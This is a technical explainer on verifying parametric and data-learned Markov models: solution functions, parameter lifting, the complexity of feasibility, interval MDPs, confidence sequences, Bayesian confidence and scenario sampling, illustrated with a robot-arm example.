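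For a model that generates text, the state is the text so far, and the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the text. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) builds a Markov chain from the network's next-token probabilities, leaves out improbable branches, and bounds the resulting error. In the simplest case, if the omitted branches have total probability 0.02, the true probability of satisfying the property lies between the value computed on the remaining chain and that value plus 0.02.

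### The probability as a formula

So far each answer holds for one set of numbers. If we are unsure whether $x$ is 0.9 or 0.8, we need to know how $p_1$ depends on it. A parametric Markov chain keeps $x$ and $y$ as unknowns. Solving the robot arm's equations without inserting numbers gives

$$p_1 = \frac{x(1-y)}{1-xy}.$$

This is the solution function of the chain. With $y = 0.5$, the requirement $p_1 \ge 0.75$ becomes $x \ge 6/7 \approx 0.857$, which is why 0.9 passed and 0.8 failed. For any $y$, the requirement is $x \ge 3/(4-y)$. An arm that never drops the part ($y = 0$) can break it a quarter of the time and still meet the requirement. The more often the arm drops the part, the better its grip has to be.

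The formula needs care when a parameter is 0 or 1. If $x = 1$ and $y$ is just below 1, the arm may drop the part many times but eventually succeeds with probability 1. At $y = 1$, that probability jumps to 0 because a transition has disappeared from the graph. Many methods therefore accept only graph-preserving parameter ranges, in which no transition probability becomes 0.

Tools can compute the solution function by state elimination, which removes states one at a time and adjusts the transitions around them. To remove $s_2$, we replace each path through it with a direct transition. The path from $s_1$ to the goal becomes a transition with probability $x(1-y)$, and the path back to $s_1$ becomes a loop with probability $xy$. The system can't stay in the loop forever, so we delete it and divide the probabilities of the other transitions out of $s_1$ by $1-xy$. The formula above is then the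 probability of the transition to the goal.

Hutschenreiter, Baier and Klein (2017), in *Parametric Markov Chains*, point out that this is essentially Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, with fractions of polynomials in place of numbers. These fractions grow, and simplifying them at each step means finding common factors, which takes a lot of computation when there are several parameters. Hutschenreiter and colleagues use a variant that avoids this search by dividing at each step by a factor known in advance.

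No variant can avoid the growth entirely if the result has to be a sum of terms. Jansen and colleagues give a chain with $n$ parameters and $n+2$ states whose solution function is $(1-x_1)(1-x_2)\cdots(1-x_n)$. This product has $2^n$ terms when multiplied out, which is more than a million for 20 parameters. With a single parameter, the computation takes polynomial time.

Real examples often fall between these extremes. For a circuit model with about 300,000 states, the solution function had 4,640 terms and took about 90 seconds to compute. For a network of 76 random variables with 200 parameters, the function had about 7.5 million terms and took about 400 seconds. The order in which states are removed makes a large difference, and tools choose it by rules of thumb.

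If the exact formula is too hard to compute, a simpler formula can approximate it. Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, draw parameter values at random, compute the satisfaction probability for each, and fit a low-degree polynomial to the results. The fit also yields an error margin $\lambda$. With confidence $1-\eta$, the polynomial is within $\lambda$ of the true probability for all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of parameter values under the sampling distribution.

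This makes it possible to analyse two kinds of model that are hard to treat exactly. One is a parametric MDP whose best policy changes with the parameters, so the exact answer consists of many formulas for different regions. The other is a black-box model that one can only simulate, so statistical model checking supplies the values to fit.

The guarantee is weaker than a proof that covers every parameter value. Even if the fitted polynomial stays more than $\lambda$ above the threshold everywhere, the model may violate the requirement on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the parameter values, and the guarantee does not identify which ones.

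### Questions about a region

A region is a set of parameter values, usually a box with an interval for each parameter. Engineers may know, for example, that $x$ lies between 0.90 and 0.95. Jansen and colleagues distinguish several problems:

- Feasibility: does at least one point in the region satisfy the requirement?
- Region verification: do all points satisfy it (the region is accepting), do all violate it (rejecting), or are there some of each (inconclusive)?
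- Partitioning: which part of the region satisfies the requirement and which part violates it? The approximate version may leave a small share undecided, such as 5% of the volume.

For the robot arm, the solution function rises with $x$ and falls with $y$, so the lowest and highest values in a box are at two of its corners:

| Region | Lowest $p_1$ | Highest $p_1$ | Verdict for $p_1 \ge 0.75$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
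| $0.90 \le x \le 0.95$, $0.4 \le y \le 0.6$ | 0.783 | 0.919 | accepting |
| $0.80 \le x \le 0.90$, $0.4 \le y \le 0.6$ | 0.615 | 0.844 | inconclusive |
| $0.70 \le x \le 0.80$, $0.4 \le y \le 0.6$ | 0.483 | 0.706 | rejecting |

The exact partition is the curve $x = 3/(4-y)$, and the arm meets the requirement in about 14% of the unit square.

Checking two corners was enough only because $p_1$ is monotone in each parameter. In many chains, increasing a parameter raises the probability through its effect in one state and lowers it through its effect in another, so the extreme values may be inside the box. Deciding whether a solution function is monotone is hard, although quick tests often succeed.

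### Parameter lifting

Parameter lifting gives sound bounds for a whole region without computing the solution function. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016) introduced it, and Jansen and colleagues explain it with a chain in which $y$ occurs in two states, A and B. From the initial state, the chain moves to A with probability $x$ and to B with probability $1-x$. From A it moves to B with probability $y$ and otherwise to an error state. From B it moves to A with probability $y$ and otherwise stops safely. In the region, $x$ lies between 0.1 and 0.8 and $y$ between 0.4 and 0.7, and the probability of an error must be at most 0.8.

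A low $y$ makes an error more likely in A but less likely in B, so it isn't obvious which $y$ is worst. Lifting gets around this in three steps:

1. Give each state its own copy of the parameter. A now has $y_A$ and B has $y_B$, and the two may differ.
2. Replace each copy by a choice between the two ends of its interval. Each copy now affects only one state, so the highest and lowest error probabilities occur at the ends. The result is an ordinary MDP with two actions in each of these states and no unknowns.
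3. Compute the highest error probability over all policies of this MDP.

The worst policy picks $x = 0.8$, $y_A = 0.4$ and $y_B = 0.7$, which gives an error probability of $47/60 \approx 0.783$. This is below 0.8, so the region is accepting.

The bound is sound because the MDP includes the behavior of every chain in the region. The MDP also allows behavior that no such chain has, such as using two values of $y$ at once, which makes the bound loose. The chain is small enough to solve exactly, and its error probability is $(x + (1-x)y)/(1+y)$, which is at most 0.629 in this region.

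Suppose the limit is 0.75 instead of 0.8. The bound of 0.783 is above this limit, so it no longer shows that the region is accepting. We therefore split the region and repeat the procedure on each part. For $y$ between 0.4 and 0.55 the bound is 0.700, and for $y$ between 0.55 and 0.7 it is 0.688. Both parts are accepting, so the whole region is too. Splitting tightens the bounds because the copies of $y$ can't differ as much within a smaller part.

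If a region contains both good and bad points, splitting continues along the boundary between them. Tools therefore also test individual points, because a single violation shows that the region isn't accepting. They stop when the undecided part is small enough. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2019) explains that Storm builds the lifted MDP once and only replaces the numbers for each region, because the graph is always the same. Storm looks for a verdict with fast approximate arithmetic and then confirms it with exact fractions.

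Lifting works for models with millions of states, but it becomes impractical with many parameters. Halving the interval of each of $n$ parameters produces $2^n$ boxes, and Jansen and colleagues put the practical limit at about 15 parameters unless the dependencies between states matter little. Lifting can also be slow with only one parameter. For a protocol with 33 states and one parameter, it decided 64% of the parameter range within milliseconds but only another 2% in the following hour, while a general solver for polynomial inequalities covered 99% in 15 seconds. Lifting was faster than the solver on a circuit model with two parameters.

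In *Generalized Parameter Lifting*, Heck, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) tighten the bound before splitting the parameter region. In their example, the probability of reaching a target is $p(1-p)q$, with $p$ between 0.3 and 0.6 and $q$ between 0.6 and 0.7. The true maximum is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.175$. Treating the two steps that involve $p$ separately gives an upper bound of $0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.294$, which is too high to prove a limit of 0.2. Proving that limit by splitting the region takes at least six checks.

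Their "big-step" transformation merges the two steps into one with probability $p(1-p)$, which lies between 0.21 and 0.25 in this region. The bound is then $0.25 \times 0.7 = 0.175$, and one check suffices. Since $p(1-p)$ rises and then falls, its extreme values need not be at the ends of the interval for $p$, so the original method can't handle it. Heck and colleagues therefore replace the lifted MDP with an interval Markov chain, in which each transition probability may take any value in a given interval. Their method took seconds to solve some models with up to 100 parameters that standard lifting could not solve.

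### How hard feasibility is

Feasibility for the robot arm asks whether there are real numbers $x$, $y$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ such that

$$0 < x, y < 1, \quad p_1 = x\,p_2, \quad p_2 = y\,p_1 + (1-y), \quad p_1 \ge \tfrac34.$$

The existential theory of the reals (ETR) is the problem of deciding whether any real numbers satisfy a given combination of polynomial equations and inequalities. Feasibility for parametric Markov chains is complete for ETR, which means that we can write every feasibility problem in this form, as above, and efficiently translate every ETR problem into a feasibility problem for some chain. A fast general method for feasibility would therefore give a fast method for every ETR problem, including deciding whether a polynomial in many variables has a real root.

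The translation into a chain is surprisingly direct. Jansen and colleagues use the polynomial $-2x^2y + y$, which has a negative coefficient and so doesn't look like a probability. It equals $2(1-x)xy + 2(1-x)y + 2(1-y) + y - 2$. Asking whether it can be at least $c$ is therefore the same as asking whether

$$\tfrac28(1-x)xy + \tfrac28(1-x)y + \tfrac28(1-y) + \tfrac18 y \;\ge\; \tfrac{c+2}{8}.$$

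The left-hand side is the probability that the chain reaches a goal. The chain first picks one of four branches with probabilities 2/8, 2/8, 2/8 and 1/8 (the remaining 1/8 leads to a dead end) and then takes one step for each factor in that branch.

ETR problems are at least as hard as those in NP, the class that includes scheduling and logical satisfiability problems, and can be solved in polynomial memory. Known algorithms take time exponential in the number of variables. Junges and colleagues prove that feasibility is ETR-complete even when every parametric transition has the form $x$ or $1-x$. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of ETR-complete problems, lists feasibility for chains without cycles and a threshold of 1/2. These results concern requirements with "≥" or "≤". For ">" and "<", Junges and colleagues show only that feasibility is NP-hard.

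Feasibility for Markov chains takes only polynomial time if the number of parameters is fixed in advance, say at three, while the number of states may grow. The solution function helps explain this because it removes the unknowns $p_s$, one per state, and leaves an inequality in the parameters alone. For parametric MDPs with a fixed number of parameters, Junges and colleagues show that feasibility is in NP.

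A region is accepting if no point in it violates the requirement, so proving this means showing that a violation is infeasible. In general, this is as hard as deciding feasibility. For interval Markov chains, however, the same check takes polynomial time, so generalized lifting replaces one hard problem with a series of easy ones, though the series can be very long.

In practice, finding one parameter setting that satisfies a property is far easier than proving that every setting in a region does, because an ordinary model check can confirm a guess. Searching for a repair is a problem of the first kind, called feasibility. Optimization methods have solved feasibility problems for chains with hundreds of thousands of states and tens of thousands of parameters, far larger than the chains that parameter lifting can verify.

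### Continuous time and infinitely many states

The chains above move in steps and have finitely many states. Two papers from 2026 extend the analysis of unknown parameters beyond these limits.

van de Glind, Volk and Willemse (2026), in *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability*, treat systems that wait for a random time in some states and offer a choice of action in others. The parameters can include the rates at which events happen, such as a machine's failures per hour. Until then, one could check a requirement like "repair the machine within ten hours with probability at least 0.9" for such systems only if every rate was known. Now one can check it for a whole range of rates.

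Their method cuts time into short steps of length $\delta$, which produces a parametric MDP, and then applies parameter lifting. For a time limit $t$ and a highest rate $\lambda$, cutting up time changes the probability by at most

$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}(1+\lambda\delta)^{t/\delta}.$$

The discretization error can be made as small as desired by using more time steps, but fast events require a great many. If the highest rate is 10 per hour and the limit is ten hours, 10,000 steps still leave a possible error of 0.39, and reducing it to 0.001 takes about five million steps. Discretization was also the main bottleneck in the experiments of van de Glind and colleagues.

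If the state is a position or a temperature, there are infinitely many states and we can't write down an equation for each. One alternative is a supermartingale certificate. In its simplest form, this is a function $V$ on the states that is never negative, is at least 1 in every bad state, and does not increase on average from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching a bad state is then at most the value of $V$ at the start. This bound holds for runs of any length, even though we only check the conditions over single steps.

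In *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, Mallik and Žikelić (2026) extend this method to models with unknown parameters by treating the parameters as a part of the state that never changes during a run. A single function $V(u,s)$ of parameters $u$ and state $s$ can then prove that the requirement holds for a whole region of parameter values. In the running example, a point starts between positions 2 and 3 on a line, and the controller pushes it forward by up to 0.6 per step. Two unknown parameters set a constant drift and the strength of the random disturbance. The point must reach position 90 with probability at least 0.9.

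This is the first method to verify parametric MDPs with continuous states and actions over unlimited time. The experiments so far cover only random walks like this one. The method also produces a controller, written as a formula in the state and the parameters. It guarantees that a suitable controller exists for each parameter value, so whoever runs the system has to know the value to use the right controller.

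### Transition probabilities from a machine-learning model

Many Markov models predict their transition probabilities from features instead of estimating them by counting transitions. A hospital might use age and sex to predict a patient's risk of dying, and a factory might use sensor readings to predict a machine's failure rate. The parameters are then outputs of another learned model, and the region to check is a set of feature values, such as all patients over 65. In *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters*, Maaz and Chan (2025) compute the best and worst cases over such a set.

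For a fixed chain, the equations $p_s = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,p_{s'}$ are linear, because only the $p_s$ are unknown. Here the $P(s,s')$ depend on the features, so they are unknown too. Each equation then contains products of two unknowns, which makes the task a bilinear program. Further constraints link the transition probabilities to the features through the machine-learning model. Decision trees and ReLU networks can be encoded using variables that can only be 0 or 1, which record, for example, whether a ReLU unit is active. The functions that turn a network's outputs into probabilities are curved, so the solver approximates them with linear pieces and refines the approximation as it runs.

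General solvers can handle such problems in principle, but they are slow because they start with almost no bounds on the unknowns. Maaz and Chan therefore compute bounds before running the solver on the full problem. They find the smallest and largest value of each machine-learning output, use these to derive intervals for the transition probabilities, and then bound the unknowns in the chain's equations.

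They present the method for the total discounted reward a chain collects, where each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by $\lambda$, and extend it to reachability probabilities. For example, with rewards between 0 and 100 per step and $\lambda = 0.97$, the total is between 0 and $100/(1-0.97) \approx 3{,}333$. A crude limit like this was the most useful part of the method. Adding it made the solver about 153 times faster in one experiment, while a more elaborate procedure for tightening it brought no measurable gain.

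In tests on randomly generated problems, the method was on average 117 times faster than the solver alone for decision trees of depth 6 (0.7 seconds instead of 82) and 391 times faster for depth 8 (1.7 seconds instead of 665). With neural networks, the solver alone timed out on every problem, even with a single hidden layer of five units. The method solved all problems with one hidden layer and most with two, but often timed out with two layers of 20 units. These networks are tiny by current standards. Maaz and Chan suggest adding specialized techniques for bounding network outputs.

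Maaz and Chan's healthcare case concerns patients who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital. The chain has 20 states for the degree of disability at discharge, the years that follow, and death. A decision tree trained on data from 22,017 cardiac arrests in Canada predicts the probability of each degree of disability from the patient's age and sex, the circumstances of the arrest and the time until defibrillation. They found that the maximum net monetary benefit, a measure that combines health gains and costs, is about 50% higher for men than for women. They got this result from the trained tree, without simulating patients or using the original patient records.

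This example is easier than the general problem because the tree predicts only the state in which a patient starts. The transition probabilities and rewards are fixed numbers from the medical literature, so the chain's equations contain no products of unknowns. The result also compares the best case for each sex, which may belong to an unusual combination of features, and gives little information about the average patient.

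## When the parameters were estimated from data

Suppose the robot arm from the previous section tried to pick up a part 100 times and succeeded 90 times, and we know $y = 0.5$ exactly. The fitted chain has $x = 0.9$ and a satisfaction probability of $x/(2-x) = 0.818$, so it meets the requirement of 0.75. This probability is exact for the fitted chain, but the real arm may have a different $x$. An arm with $x = 0.85$ has a satisfaction probability of only 0.739, and it would produce 90 or more successes in 100 trials about one time in ten.

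The Clopper–Pearson interval lists the values of $x$ that remain plausible after the trials. At confidence level 0.95, its lower end is the value of $x$ for which 90 or more successes would have probability 2.5%, and its upper end is the value for which 90 or fewer would have probability 2.5%. The arm's satisfaction probability rises with $x$, so we can insert the two ends into the formula:

| Successful picks | Interval for $x$ | Satisfaction probability | Verdict at 0.75 |
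| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 of 100 | 0.824 to 0.951 | 0.700 to 0.907 | inconclusive |
| 900 of 1,000 | 0.880 to 0.918 | 0.785 to 0.848 | satisfied |

More trials can settle the first case, but more computing would not. *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (2021) describes the same method for chains with several parameters, computing an interval for each parameter and then using the solution function to get an interval for the property.

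The problem also affects conclusions that don't involve a threshold. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) describes a learned model of sepsis treatment in which a different dose at one step would have prevented a bad outcome. But other models that fit the same patient records may predict the bad outcome whatever the dose at that step.

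### An interval for every transition

Most models have too many unknown probabilities for a formula. The usual construction, which Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, take as their starting point, replaces the formula with an interval MDP:

1. For every state $s$ and action $a$, count how often the data contain that pair and how often each next state $s'$ followed.
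2. Turn each pair of counts into an interval for the transition probability. A state and action that never occur in the data get the interval from 0 to 1.
3. Divide the total error budget $\delta$ among the intervals. The probability that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities (the union bound), so with $m$ intervals each gets confidence level $1 - \delta/m$.
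4. Compute the satisfaction probability for the worst transition probabilities that the intervals allow.

Suppose we don't know the arm's $y$ either, and in 900 separate trials of the placing step it drops the part 450 times. We split the error budget of 0.05 equally between the two intervals, so each needs confidence level 0.975. With 900 successful picks in 1,000, $x$ is then at least 0.877 and $y$ at most 0.538. The worst combination gives a satisfaction probability of about 0.767, which still meets the requirement.

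By the Okamoto bound, splitting an error budget of 0.001 evenly among a million transitions makes each interval only about 1.7 times as wide as it would be if one transition had the whole budget. The larger problem is that many transitions may have only a handful of observations.

For step 4, robust value iteration replaces the equation for each state outside the goal with

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,V(s'),$$

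where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains all probability distributions that respect the intervals. The inner minimum is easy to find. Give every next state its lower limit, then hand out the remaining probability, starting with the next state that has the lowest value. For example, let three next states have values 1, 0.6 and 0, with intervals from 0.5 to 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.05 to 0.15. The lower limits add up to 0.75. Of the remaining 0.25, the worst state can take 0.10 and the middle one takes 0.15, so the result is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.35 \times 0.6 = 0.71$. To check a fixed policy, leave out the maximum over actions.

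We repeat this for all states until the values settle. If the values start at 0 outside the goal, they approach the worst-case probability from below, so stopping early still gives a valid lower bound. Starting from 1 gives upper values, but these can get stuck above the right answer. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, give an example in which the upper value stays at 1 while the lower one soon reaches 0.1. They multiply the upper values by a factor slightly below 1 in every round, which makes the upper and lower values converge but introduces a small error.

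The final guarantee is

$$\Pr\nolimits_D\big(V^{\pi}_{\text{worst}} \le V^{\pi}_{\text{true}} \ \text{ for every policy } \pi\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The bound can fail only if the true MDP lies outside the interval MDP, which happens with probability at most $\delta$ over the data $D$. If the true MDP lies inside, the bound holds for all policies at once, so one can choose the policy after seeing the data without correcting for the selection, unlike in the earlier example, where twenty candidates were each tested separately.

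The worst case can be too cautious a choice while a policy is still in training. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) learn an interval MDP during training and use it for a shield, which blocks actions that are too risky. Suppose the interval MDP puts an action's probability of leading to an unsafe state between 10% and 30%, and the acceptable limit is 20%. A worst-case shield uses the 30% and blocks the action. If it blocks too many actions, the policy never collects the data that would narrow the interval. An optimistic shield uses the 10% and allows the action, which speeds up learning but gives up the guarantee during training.

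### Transitions that share a parameter

The construction so far treats every transition probability as a separate unknown. In many systems they depend on a few common quantities. Suppose that a rover has to send ten messages from ten places over the same radio channel, and that 99 of 100 test messages got through from each place. With ten separate intervals at total confidence 0.95, the lower limit for each place is about 0.921, and the worst-case probability that all ten messages get through is $0.921^{10} \approx 0.44$. If we know that the channel is equally reliable everywhere, we can pool the tests. With 990 successes in 1,000, the lower limit is 0.982 and the worst case is 0.83. (The plain estimate is $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$.)

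This pooling is called parameter tying. It narrows the intervals because each one uses more data and the budget covers fewer of them. But it only works when transitions have exactly the same formula. In the rover example of Schnitzer and colleagues, communication succeeds with probability $v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2$, where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the unknown reliabilities of two satellite channels and the known weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ depend on the rover's position. Different positions have different formulas, so tying can't pool their data.

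Their method first pools whatever it can and computes an interval $[l_f, u_f]$ for each distinct formula $f$. It then keeps the parameter values that agree with all the intervals:

$$\mathcal{U} = \{\theta : l_f \le f(\theta) \le u_f \ \text{ for every formula } f\}.$$

In a small example with invented numbers, a rover's success probability at position A is $\theta_1$, with interval 0.80 to 0.90. At position B it is $0.5\,\theta_1 + 0.5\,\theta_2$, with interval 0.85 to 0.90. At position C it is $0.2\,\theta_1 + 0.8\,\theta_2$, but the rover has never been there, so interval learning alone allows anything from 0 to 1. The intervals at A and B restrict $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ enough to put the probability at C between 0.82 and 0.96.

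Their first theorem states that $\mathcal{U}$ contains the true parameters with probability at least $1-\delta$. This holds because the true parameters satisfy every constraint whenever all the intervals are correct. The worst case over $\mathcal{U}$ is therefore a valid lower bound with the same confidence.

Computing the worst case over $\mathcal{U}$ is NP-hard in general, because the same parameter values have to apply in every state. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore use larger sets that are easier to handle, and the guarantee survives because a larger set still contains the truth:

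- The tightest of these sets lets the worst case use a different point of $\mathcal{U}$ in each state, much as parameter lifting does. Each update of a state then requires solving a linear program, which means minimizing a linear expression under linear constraints.
- A cheaper option is to compute the lowest and highest value of each formula over $\mathcal{U}$ once and use the results as a new interval MDP.
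- Cheapest of all is to compute only the range of each parameter and derive the intervals from those ranges.

Bounding each parameter separately can lose information. In the example, $\theta_1$ ranges from 0.80 to 0.90 and $\theta_2$ from 0.80 to 1. These ranges alone allow a probability between 0.80 and 0.95 at position B, which is wider than the interval we measured there. For formulas with products of parameters, the method replaces each product with linear inequalities that enclose it.

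In the experiments, each method received the same 100,000 simulated runs and computed bounds on the value of the true model's best policy, at confidence level 0.999:

| Benchmark | Pooling only | Range of each parameter | Range of each formula | Separate choice per state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft, 5,463 states (probability) | 0.670 to 0.814 | 0.618 to 0.828 | 0.719 to 0.767 | 0.725 to 0.761 |
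| Mars rover, 191,868 states (probability) | 0 to 0.797 | 0.177 to 0.833 | 0.488 to 0.515 | no result in two hours |
| Engagement, 1,994 states (expected reward) | 38.4 to 49.3 | 16.6 to 5,422 | 39.8 to 45.0 | 39.8 to 45.0 |

For the rover, pooling alone could not exclude a success probability of 0. Using the range of each formula narrowed the bounds to a width of 0.027 and took 115 seconds instead of 92. Using formula ranges seems to be the best default, though it timed out on a model with 185,209 distinct formulas. For that model, using the range of each parameter still gave useful bounds.

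All of this depends on knowing the formulas. If the channel is worse in some places than the formulas allow, the narrower bounds may be wrong even though the wide ones are right.

### Intervals that include zero

If a possible next state never appears in 100 observations, the 95% interval for its probability runs from 0 to about 0.036. Whether the interval includes 0 can matter far more than its width. For example, a machine that retries a step until it succeeds will eventually succeed with probability 1 if each attempt has at least a 0.0001 probability of success. If the interval includes 0, the worst case is a machine that never succeeds, so the guaranteed probability of eventual success is 0.

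Bahmani and colleagues call an interval MDP stable if every transition either has a positive lower limit or is impossible. In an unstable one, the worst case can give some transitions probability zero, which changes the graph. Robust value iteration handles this without modification for requirements such as "reach the goal", but the difference matters for requirements about endless behavior, such as "return to the charging station again and again". Model checkers translate these into an automaton, a small machine that tracks whether a run meets the requirement. For stable models, the automata used for ordinary MDPs still work, and the graph alone determines which states meet the requirement with probability 1. For unstable models, checking becomes a game against an opponent who picks the transition probabilities, and it needs a more restricted type of automaton that is often much larger.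 The stable method handled drone models with up to 14.9 million transitions.

If we know that a transition is possible, we can replace a lower limit of 0 on its probability with a tiny positive number. Brorholt and colleagues build this knowledge into their model by requiring every interval to exclude 0. This knowledge cannot come from the counts, because no finite number of observations can distinguish an impossible transition from a very rare one.

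### Checking while the data come in

If we run more trials after the inconclusive result with 100, we can't recompute the Clopper–Pearson interval after every trial and stop as soon as the arm passes, because the interval is valid only for a number of trials fixed in advance. Each check is another chance to get a misleading interval, so the error probability can be far above 5%. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some true probabilities, at least one of the intervals is certain to be wrong if the checks go on forever. It also reports that most earlier methods for MDPs reused the full error budget at every check, which invalidates their correctness proofs.

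A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$ that are all correct together with high probability:

$$\Pr(\text{for every } n:\ x \in C_n) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The difference from an ordinary interval is that "for every $n$" is inside the probability. One simple way to get this guarantee is to divide the allowed failure probability among the checks, for example by giving check $i$ the share $6/(\pi^2 i^2)$. These shares add up to 1, so the union bound applies however many checks we make. The first check gets 61% of the allowed failure probability and the second gets 15%.

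The union bound ignores the fact that successive checks use mostly the same data. A better method tests every candidate value $q$ for the success probability. Before each trial, make a forecast from the earlier trials. Then divide the probability that the forecasts assigned to the observed results by the probability that $q$ assigns to them. If the forecasts begin with all values of $x$ equally likely, this ratio after $k$ successes in $n$ trials is

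$$M_n(q) = \frac{\int_0^1 u^k(1-u)^{n-k}\,du}{q^k(1-q)^{n-k}}.$$

If $q$ is the true value, the expected ratio is 1 at every step, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the ratio ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. The interval therefore consists of all $q$ with a ratio below $1/\delta$.

For 90 successes in 100 trials, this gives an interval of 0.772 to 0.971, instead of the Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.824 to 0.951. For 900 in 1,000, the lower end is 0.862 instead of 0.880. With that lower end, the arm's satisfaction probability is at least 0.757, so it narrowly passes, and checking after every trial would have been legitimate.

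Kueffner and colleagues also apply the test to the whole distribution over next states. This bounds the value in the equation for $V(s)$ without an interval for each transition. In their benchmarks, this method needed on average 1.3 times as many samples as the best method for each model, while the earlier sound method, which they reimplemented with corrections, needed 50 times as many.

### A distribution over the parameters

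A Bayesian analysis describes what we know about $x$ with a probability distribution. Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, use a Beta distribution with two settings: a best guess $p_0$ and a strength $n_0$, which is the number of trials the guess is worth. After $k$ successes in $n$ trials, the posterior distribution has strength $n_0 + n$ and mean

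$$\frac{n_0}{n_0+n}\,p_0 + \frac{n}{n_0+n}\cdot\frac{k}{n}.$$

To check a requirement, one needs its satisfaction function, which is 1 for parameter values that meet the requirement and 0 for the others. The confidence that the system meets the requirement is the posterior probability of the values where the function is 1. *Data-driven and Model-based Verification* (2015) introduces this definition for models learned from measurements, and *Automated Experiment Design for Data-Efficient Verification of Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2017) applies it to PCTL formulas, estimating the integral by random sampling. The arm meets its requirement if $x \ge 6/7$. After 90 successes in 100 trials, the answer depends on the prior:

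| Prior for $x$ | Posterior mean | Confidence that the arm meets the requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All values equally likely | 0.892 | 0.87 |
| Guess 0.80, worth 40 trials | 0.871 | 0.71 |
| Guess 0.95, worth 40 trials | 0.914 | 0.98 |

If we require a confidence of 0.95, only the optimistic prior leads to acceptance. With 900 successes in 1,000 trials, all three priors give a confidence above 0.999.

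This confidence differs from Belzner and Gabor's "subjective satisfaction". With the first prior, the satisfaction probability averaged over the posterior is about 0.81, which is above 0.75, even though there is a 13% chance that the arm doesn't meet the requirement.

Experts rarely know how often a robot fails in one internal step, but they may know how often whole missions succeed. Gerasimou and Zhao use such knowledge to construct the prior. For a fruit-picking robot, they might know that 200 earlier missions had a success rate of 0.8 and took 4.75 seconds on average. Their method searches for parameter distributions that reproduce these figures, then uses those distributions to analyse a property nobody has measured, such as energy use.

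Mission data may not determine the parameters, though. Our arm has a satisfaction probability of 0.818 with $x = 0.9$ and $y = 0.5$, but also with $x = 0.818$ and $y = 0$. It needs 1.8 attempts per job on average in the first case and exactly one in the second, so it would use different amounts of energy. Including mission durations in the data helps tell such cases apart.

### Sampling whole models

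In some systems the parameters themselves vary. The wind that pushes a drone off course has a different strength every day, so there is no single true value to estimate. Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, ask on what share $F$ of days the drone can meet its requirement. They assume that one can sample days, for example from weather records, but not that one knows the distribution of wind strengths.

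Their method draws $N$ parameter values and runs an ordinary model check for each. In the simplest version, one sets the threshold afterwards, at the worst result among the $N$ samples. With confidence $\beta$, the share of all days that do at least as well is then

$$F \ge (1-\beta)^{1/N}.$$

Suppose exactly a share $\eta$ of days reaches a certain level. Fewer days than that can match the worst sampled result only if all $N$ sampled days reach this level, which happens with probability $\eta^N$. Setting $\eta^N = 1-\beta$ gives the bound. At confidence 0.9, ten samples guarantee a share of 0.794 and a hundred samples guarantee 0.977. Guaranteeing a share of 0.99 at confidence 0.999 requires 688 samples.

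If the threshold is fixed in advance, some samples may violate the requirement. With $k$ violations, the lower bound is the solution $t$ of

$$\frac{1-\beta}{N} = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}(1-t)^i\,t^{N-i}.$$

For 20 violations in 100 samples and $\beta = 0.9$, this gives 0.654, which is cautious. With a fixed threshold, each sampled day is either a success or a failure, so a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound also applies. It omits the division by $N$ and gives about 0.74.

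The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the model or the number of parameters. The drone model has about 10,000 states and 900 parameters, while parameter lifting can handle only about 15 parameters. Badings and colleagues used 5,000 samples and assumed uniformly distributed weather conditions. They found with confidence 0.9999 that on at least 90.6% of days, the drone can reach its target safely with probability at least 0.9. The computation took under ten minutes.

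The drone may use a different policy each day, since the method assumes that the operator sees the weather before choosing one. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) looks for a single policy that works for all the samples and bounds the risk that it fails for a new one. Both approaches assume exact knowledge of each sampled model. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024), Schnitzer, Abate and Parker drop this assumption. They learn an interval MDP for every sampled environment and give one guarantee that accounts for both the error in these learned models and the error from sampling only finitely many environments.

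### What the guarantees assume

An interval guarantee holds for every possible true value of $x$ and needs no prior, but its confidence level describes the procedure, not this particular arm. The Bayesian calculation gives a probability that this arm meets the requirement, but that probability depends on the prior. If arms come from a factory whose output matches the prior, about 95% of the arms to which we assign confidence 0.95 will meet the requirement. For an arm that is very unlikely under the prior, the stated confidence can be badly wrong until there are enough data to outweigh the prior.

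The interval seems the better default for a safety decision about a single system, because nobody has to defend a choice of prior. The Bayesian method is more attractive when trials are expensive and good records of similar systems exist.

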